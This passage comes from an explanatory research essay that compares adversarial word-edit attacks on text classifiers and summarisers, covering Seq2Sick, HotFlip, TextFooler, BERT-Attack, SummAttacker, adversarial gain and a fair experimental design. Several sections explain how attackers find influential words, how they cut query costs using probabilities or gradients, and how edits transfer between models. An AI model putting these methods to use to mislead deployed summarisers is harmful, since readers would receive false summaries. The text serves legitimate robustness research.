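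However, the source of these figures is unclear. Cheng and colleagues credit them to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), but that paper's experiments are all on classifiers. Cheng and colleagues may have applied the HotFlip method to the other tasks themselves. They also say that Seq2Sick easily reaches 100% success when any change in the output counts, so compression offers little protection against an attacker who can change more words.

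They also attacked a transformer, the type of model that includes BART and T5. The one-keyword attack succeeded 17% less often than against their LSTM, although it edited the input more heavily. Its success rate against the LSTM was almost 100%, so it must still have worked on the transformer about 83% of the time. This suggests that transformers are harder to steer than LSTMs. It doesn't show whether summarisers are harder to attack than classifiers, because a classifier can be a transformer too.

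### The case that summarisers are easier

A summariser has a huge number of possible outputs, which makes it harder for an attacker to force a specific one. But this helps an attacker who will accept any error, because almost all of those outputs are wrong, while a classifier with four labels has only three wrong answers.

A summary also has many tokens that an attack could change. Suppose an edit to the input gives each token an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error in $T$ tokens is then $1 - 0.98^T$, which is 18% for 10 tokens and 64% for 50. In practice, a wrong token changes the probabilities of those after it, so errors tend to cluster. Fewer summaries would then contain errors than this calculation implies, but those that did would contain more of them.

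Small edits have also caused large measured losses. SummAttacker cut a summariser's ROUGE-1 score by about a tenth by changing one word. After Thota and Nilizadeh edited the opening sentences, BART left those sentences out of most of its summaries. But neither result is a count of errors, so neither can be compared directly with a classifier's error rate.

### A flipped label and a changed summary

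One HotFlip example is a news report about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a township in South Africa. The classifier labelled it "World" with 57% confidence, but after the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", it labelled the report "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. The story is still world news, so the new label is wrong and the attack succeeded. If the output were a summary, someone would have to judge how much worse it had become.

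Counting flipped labels also hides how much each attack affected the model. In a two-way choice, an attack that lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success, while one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as a failure, despite its much larger effect.

More edits preserve a text's correct label than its correct summary, so an edit that is fair in an attack on a classifier may be unfair in an attack on a summariser. Changing "wildfire" to "bonfire", for example, leaves a report in the same news category but changes what a good summary should include. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe a similar problem when an attacker moves between two classification tasks. Replacing "kid" with "girl" may not affect the sentiment of a text, but "a girl is running" doesn't follow from "a kid is running".

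Another weakness of Cheng and colleagues' comparison is that image classifiers differ from summarisers in both input and output, so it can't show which difference matters. A text classifier is a better test because it takes text as input, like a summariser, but has a short list of possible outputs, like an image classifier. If text classifiers turned out to be as hard to attack as summarisers, the difficulty of editing text would explain it, rather than the number of possible summaries.

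### Attacks on text classifiers

TextFooler, an attack built by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn to measure how much the probability of the correct label falls. It then replaces the most influential words one at a time until the predicted label changes. For each word it considers up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech, and it rejects those that change the sentence's vector too much. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the language model BERT to propose replacements that fit the context, an approach SummAttacker later adapted for summarisation.

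The table sets results on short texts side by side.

| Attack | Target | Attacker's access | Words changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | LSTM, news topics | Probabilities | 18.6% of 43 | Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 3.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, news topics | Output scores | 15.4% of 43 | Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 10.6% |
| HotFlip, word version | Convolutional network, film reviews | Gradients | One or two | 2% of correct labels flipped |
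| Seq2Sick, non-overlap | LSTM, Gigaword summaries | Gradients | 2.2 of 30 | 86.0% success |
| SummAttacker | SSTIA, Gigaword summaries | Gradients | One | ROUGE-1 fell by about a tenth |

Seq2Sick changed about 7% of the words when attacking the LSTM summariser, while TextFooler changed almost 19% when attacking the LSTM classifier. Taken at face value, these figures make the summariser look easier to attack, which is the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues' argument would suggest. But the two attackers worked under different rules. Seq2Sick could use gradients and had no direct check on meaning, whereas TextFooler couldn't use gradients and did have such a check.

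An attack's success rate can depend heavily on which changes it allows. HotFlip's word-level attack on classifiers also used gradients, but it allowed only replacements with the same part of speech and a very similar word vector. It found only 41 successful attacks that changed one or two words. Seq2Sick changed about as many words without those restrictions and succeeded 86% of the time. The restrictions probably explain much more of this gap than the difference between classifying and summarising. HotFlip's character-level attack was less restricted, ruling out only changes that turned a word into another word in the vocabulary, and it flipped 98.16% of news labels. However, it targeted a different kind of model and could change up to 10% of the characters.

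Searching for influential words also makes an attack stronger. When TextFooler changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on news topics fell only to 80.8%, compared with 12.5% when it searched for influential words. It would therefore be misleading to compare TextFooler with random typos in a document and conclude that summarisers are robust.

BERT-Attack changed 15.4% of the words (about 7) in short news items, 4.4% (about 9) in film reviews averaging 215 words, and 1.1% (about 10) in articles averaging 885 words. Long texts therefore look far more vulnerable when edits are measured as a percentage, but slightly less vulnerable when they are measured by the number of words changed. The same ambiguity affects Chen and colleagues' claim that summarisers are more vulnerable on short documents.

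Some attacks counted as successes against classifiers may also have changed the correct label, in which case the classifier was right to change its answer. Jin and colleagues had people label original and edited texts without knowing which were which, and the labels for the two versions matched for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of entailment examples.

Even with only two labels, one can be harder to force than the other. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label real news as fake but much harder to make it label fake news as real. The difficulty of forcing a particular output therefore depends only partly on the number of possible outputs.

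### Adversarial gain

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, propose a measure that works for both kinds of model. It divides the change in the output by the change in the input:

$$\beta = \frac{D_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\hat{x})\big)}{D_{\text{in}}(x, \hat{x})}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, and $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are distances. For summarisation, both are one minus the cosine similarity of sentence vectors from the InferSent encoder. A large gain means a small edit caused a large change.

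Some change in the output is normal, so Henderson and colleagues also calculate the gain between pairs of unedited examples. If two unrelated news sentences are 0.3 apart and their summaries are 0.6 apart, the gain is 2. An attack with a much higher gain than these pairs is more likely to have caused an error.

One example from Henderson and colleagues replaces "games" with "periods" in a sentence about the leading scorers after the third round of Germany's football league. The summary changes from "games standings" to "Scorers after third-round period". The input distance is 0.05 and the output distance is 0.5, which gives a gain of about 10 (9.5 before rounding). They use the example to show that a summary can share no words with the old one and still be correct. But the gain is well above the average of 2.17 for unedited pairs, so their measure would flag this correct summary as suspicious.

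In another example, the attack replaces "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a report that the Palestinian prime minister was still trying to secure the release of an Israeli soldier. The summary changes from "hamas pm insists on release of soldier" to "haniya insists gaza truce efforts continue". InferSent gives the two inputs a distance of 0.00. Henderson and colleagues add 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives a gain of 4,694. Adding 0.01 would have given about 47. The size of the gain therefore reflects an arbitrary constant and the encoder's failure to detect the edit.

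Such values can dominate an average. If 99 attacks had a gain of 10 and one had a gain of 4,694, the mean would be 57. This makes the following averages hard to trust.

| Task and output distance | Unedited pairs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, change in label probabilities | 0.85 | 13.75 |
| Sentiment, 1 if the label flips and 0 if not | 1.18 | 22.6 |
| Summarisation, InferSent distance | 2.17 | 134.62 |

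The average gain under attack is 16 to 19 times the ordinary level for sentiment and 62 times for summarisation. This difference doesn't establish that the summariser is more fragile, because Henderson and colleagues attacked the classifier with HotFlip and the summariser with Seq2Sick, and a flipped label and a distance between sentence vectors are on different scales. The estimates for sentiment are also very uncertain: the interval around one of them, 13.75, runs from −1.93 to 25.32, although a ratio of two distances can't be negative.

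Measuring the change in the input by counting changed words, instead of using InferSent, gave a more stable result. The sentiment classifier then had a gain of 0.241 (interval 0.227 to 0.255), or about one flipped label for every four changed words. A similar figure for summarisation, such as the number of new factual errors per changed word, would be easier to interpret than a ratio of vector distances.

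### The same edits on both tasks

A better comparison keeps the model and the edits the same. Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 for several classification tasks and for XSum summarisation. They then applied the same eight kinds of edit, including dropping nouns or verbs, swapping words, changing characters and adding irrelevant words. They measured robustness as the share of the original score that remained:

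$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{m_c - m_p}{m_c} = \frac{m_p}{m_c}$$

where $m_c$ is the score on clean inputs and $m_p$ the score on edited ones. Across their experiments, dropping nouns or verbs and changing characters did the most damage.

This formula puts accuracy and ROUGE on the same nominal scale, but they have different floors. T5 classified 93.6% of film-review sentences correctly and had a robustness of 0.84 when characters were changed, so its accuracy fell by 16%, to about 79%. Random guessing would get about 50% right, so T5 lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. ROUGE also has a floor, because even a summary of the wrong article shares words like "the" with the reference, but that floor depends on the collection.

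The classification tasks also differed greatly from each other. When verbs were dropped, T5 kept 96% of its score on a paraphrase-detection task but only 6% on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Removing a verb usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, which changes the correct answer, so the low score may partly come from T5 correctly labelling the altered sentences as ungrammatical. Classifiers vary too much for a single comparison with summarisers to show much about which are harder to attack.

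In *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on language models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They applied nine kinds of edit to XSum articles and to six sentiment or topic classification datasets. Summarisation and classification were each sensitive to seven of the nine. Adding extra characters harmed neither task. Deleting unimportant words harmed only classification, and adding a meaningless handle (a string like a social media username) harmed only summarisation.

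A slight loss and a severe one both count as sensitivity, so the equal counts don't mean that the tasks are equally fragile. The edits also differed in strength. Typos had little effect on long articles, and attempts to reword whole articles shortened them and changed their meaning, so Shi and colleagues edited the articles one randomly chosen sentence at a time. The weak effect of typos gives some support to the idea that a long document protects a summariser.

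More recent evidence is less direct because the same edits were not tested on both tasks. *Brittlebench* found that paraphrasing benchmark questions with a language model did comparatively little harm and sometimes improved the results of models with public weights. Typos and other changes to surface form did more harm. Paraphrasing could look more harmful in a test of summaries, because a summariser that follows the wording of its source may lose ROUGE points for a correct but reworded summary. Rewording a benchmark question does not change how its answer is scored. A difference between the two tasks could therefore come from the scoring as much as from the models.

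### The cost of searching for an attack

Attacks like TextFooler need many queries. TextFooler submitted an average of 1,134 versions of each film review to BERT, and 4,403 versions of each 885-word article, or about five per word. BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per review and 1,558 per article.

*AdvSumm* argues that this kind of search is infeasible for text generation, because the model has to run again for every token it generates. At five queries per word, attacking a 700-word article would take 3,500 summaries, or 210,000 decoder steps if each summary were 60 tokens long.

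"Infeasible" is too strong, though. The encoder reads each edited document only once, and the decoder can reuse much of its earlier computation. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities doesn't have to generate a summary for each edit. They can supply the original summary, calculate $P(y \mid \hat{x})$ for all its tokens in one pass, as in training, and then generate summaries only for the most promising edits. With gradients, the search takes even less computation, since HotFlip estimates the best single replacement from one forward pass and one backward pass.

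The full difficulty applies to a commercial chatbot that returns only text. If the chatbot picks tokens partly at random, the attacker may also need several summaries per edit to tell a real effect from chance. But each summary is more informative than a classifier's label because it shows which parts of the document the model used, so an attacker can concentrate on those sentences instead of testing every word.

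An attacker can also save queries by preparing the edits on a different model, if they transfer. When Jin and colleagues tested this with classifiers, only 10–25% of the film reviews that fooled one model also fooled another, compared with 32–51% of the entailment examples. An attacker who wants to mislead a particular summariser may therefore still need access to it.

### How to make the comparison fair

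A fair experiment would use one model and one set of news articles, each with a topic label and a reference summary. The model would classify each article in one test and summarise it in the other. The attacker would have the same access to the model and could change the same number of words in both tests. People would check that every edit left both the label and the reference summary correct, because checking only the label would allow edits like "bonfire".

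Researchers comparing the two should first test both on the same edited inputs, then let the attacker search separately for the edits that most harm each one. Without separate searches, the result would depend on which task the edits were chosen for. For example, a word that determines an article's topic may not appear in its summary. Researchers should also report the number of queries and the computing time, because an equal number of queries would give the attacker much more computing time on the summariser.

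Topic classification requires less detail than summarisation, so the experiment needs a third task to separate the difficulty of understanding a document from the difficulty of writing about it. For example, the model could choose between "court rejects appeal by mayor", which is correct, and "court accepts appeal by mayor", a task that requires the same fact as the summary but has only two possible answers. If an edit to the document makes the model write that the court accepted the appeal, but it still chooses the correct sentence, the error probably arose in writing. If it gets both wrong, it probably misread the document.

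Researchers could measure the degree of an attack's effect with the negative log-probability of the correct output, which works for both labels and summaries. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses negative log-likelihood, alongside differences in the generated text, to study corrupted inputs in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. For summaries, researchers would have to divide the score by the number of tokens, because longer texts are less probable. The score would still rise if the model switched to a different correct wording, so they would also need to count the factual errors in summaries from before and after the attack.

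A comparison should report results separately for each of the attacker's aims. If the attacker wants any error, it should compare the share of labels that become wrong with the share of summaries that gain a factual error. If the attacker wants a particular error, it should compare forcing a chosen label with forcing a chosen false statement, however the statement is worded. Requiring an exact sentence would make the summariser look safer than it is, because a paraphrase of the same false claim would mislead a reader just as much.
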